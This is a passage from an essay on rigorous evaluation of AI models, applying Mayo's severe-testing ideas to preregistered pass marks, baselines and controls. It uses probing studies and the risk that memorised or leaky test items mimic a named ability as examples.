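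Mayo (2025) describes this flexibility as a main source of impressive but spurious effects. The data fit the claim, but the procedure would have produced a good fit even if the claim were false. Discussing Karl Popper's view that scientists should sincerely try to refute their theories, Mayo (2014) argues in *Statistical Science and Philosophy of Science* that sincere effort is not enough without an objective standard.

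Evaluators can publish the pass mark, the parser and the list of baselines before running the real models. This is a form of preregistration, which Mayo (2024) counts among the welcome reforms in statistics. Evaluators can still run the baselines before publishing and use the scores to set the mark, because those runs give no information about how the real models will do.

Preregistration can also lock in a mistake. In the redesigned task, Sion first planned to count a pair as a success when the probe was right on both members, and assumed that guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time, but the correct answer always switched between the two members. A simulated probe that had no information about the correct answers, and always gave opposite answers to the two members, was right on both half the time and passed in every simulation. Sion changed the measure and recorded the change before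 collecting the relevant data. A correction at that stage is harmless because nobody yet knows whom it will help.

Changing a mark after seeing a result is more awkward, but an evaluator can do it openly. Shalev Merin's first study of computed values found a margin of 0.118 against a mark of 0.15, and reported the result as unclear. The mark for a second study was 0.025. Word problems passed it but would have failed the original mark, and bare additions failed even the lower one. The paper states all this, so readers can judge the pass for themselves. The pass would be stronger evidence if the lower mark had come from a measured floor rather than from experience with the first study.

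Where no pass mark has a strong justification, the evaluator can publish results for a range of them, as Huang and colleagues did. A conclusion that holds at every reasonable mark doesn't depend on which one the evaluator picks.

### Passing without the named ability

Even if the baselines are strong, the mark was fixed in advance and the model clears it easily, the test may measure something other than the ability it is named after. A model could pass a set of chemistry questions because it memorised them from a website, or a set of reasoning problems because it learned how their writers phrase correct options.

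Mayo's own account supports this objection. In *Response to Ben Recht’s post*, Mayo (2024) says that a genuine departure from a null hypothesis is evidence only of the kind of departure the test was probing, and doesn't establish a larger theory that would explain it. A score of 70 on the 100-question test is strong evidence against an accuracy of 40 per cent, but an understanding of chemistry is only one possible explanation for the score.

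The objection is right, and the best reply is to claim less. The evidence supports step 6, that the score doesn't come from the strategies the baselines represent. To conclude that it comes from the named ability, the evaluator has to test the remaining explanations separately. Freshly written questions would test for memorisation, and hiding the question would test whether the options give the answer away. Each test needs its own pass mark, set so that a model would probably miss it if the rival explanation were true.

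Sion's work shows why this has to be done one explanation at a time. In an exploratory version of the first task, an improved probe identified the unchosen state in 69 per cent of pairs, far above the old baselines. But only two states were possible at that point in the network, and a control that identified the chosen state and then selected the other was right in 82 per cent of pairs. The probe's score was therefore no evidence of specific information about the unchosen route. A higher pass mark would not have helped, because the control outscored the probe. Sion had to redesign the task so that identifying the chosen state no longer revealed the unchosen one.
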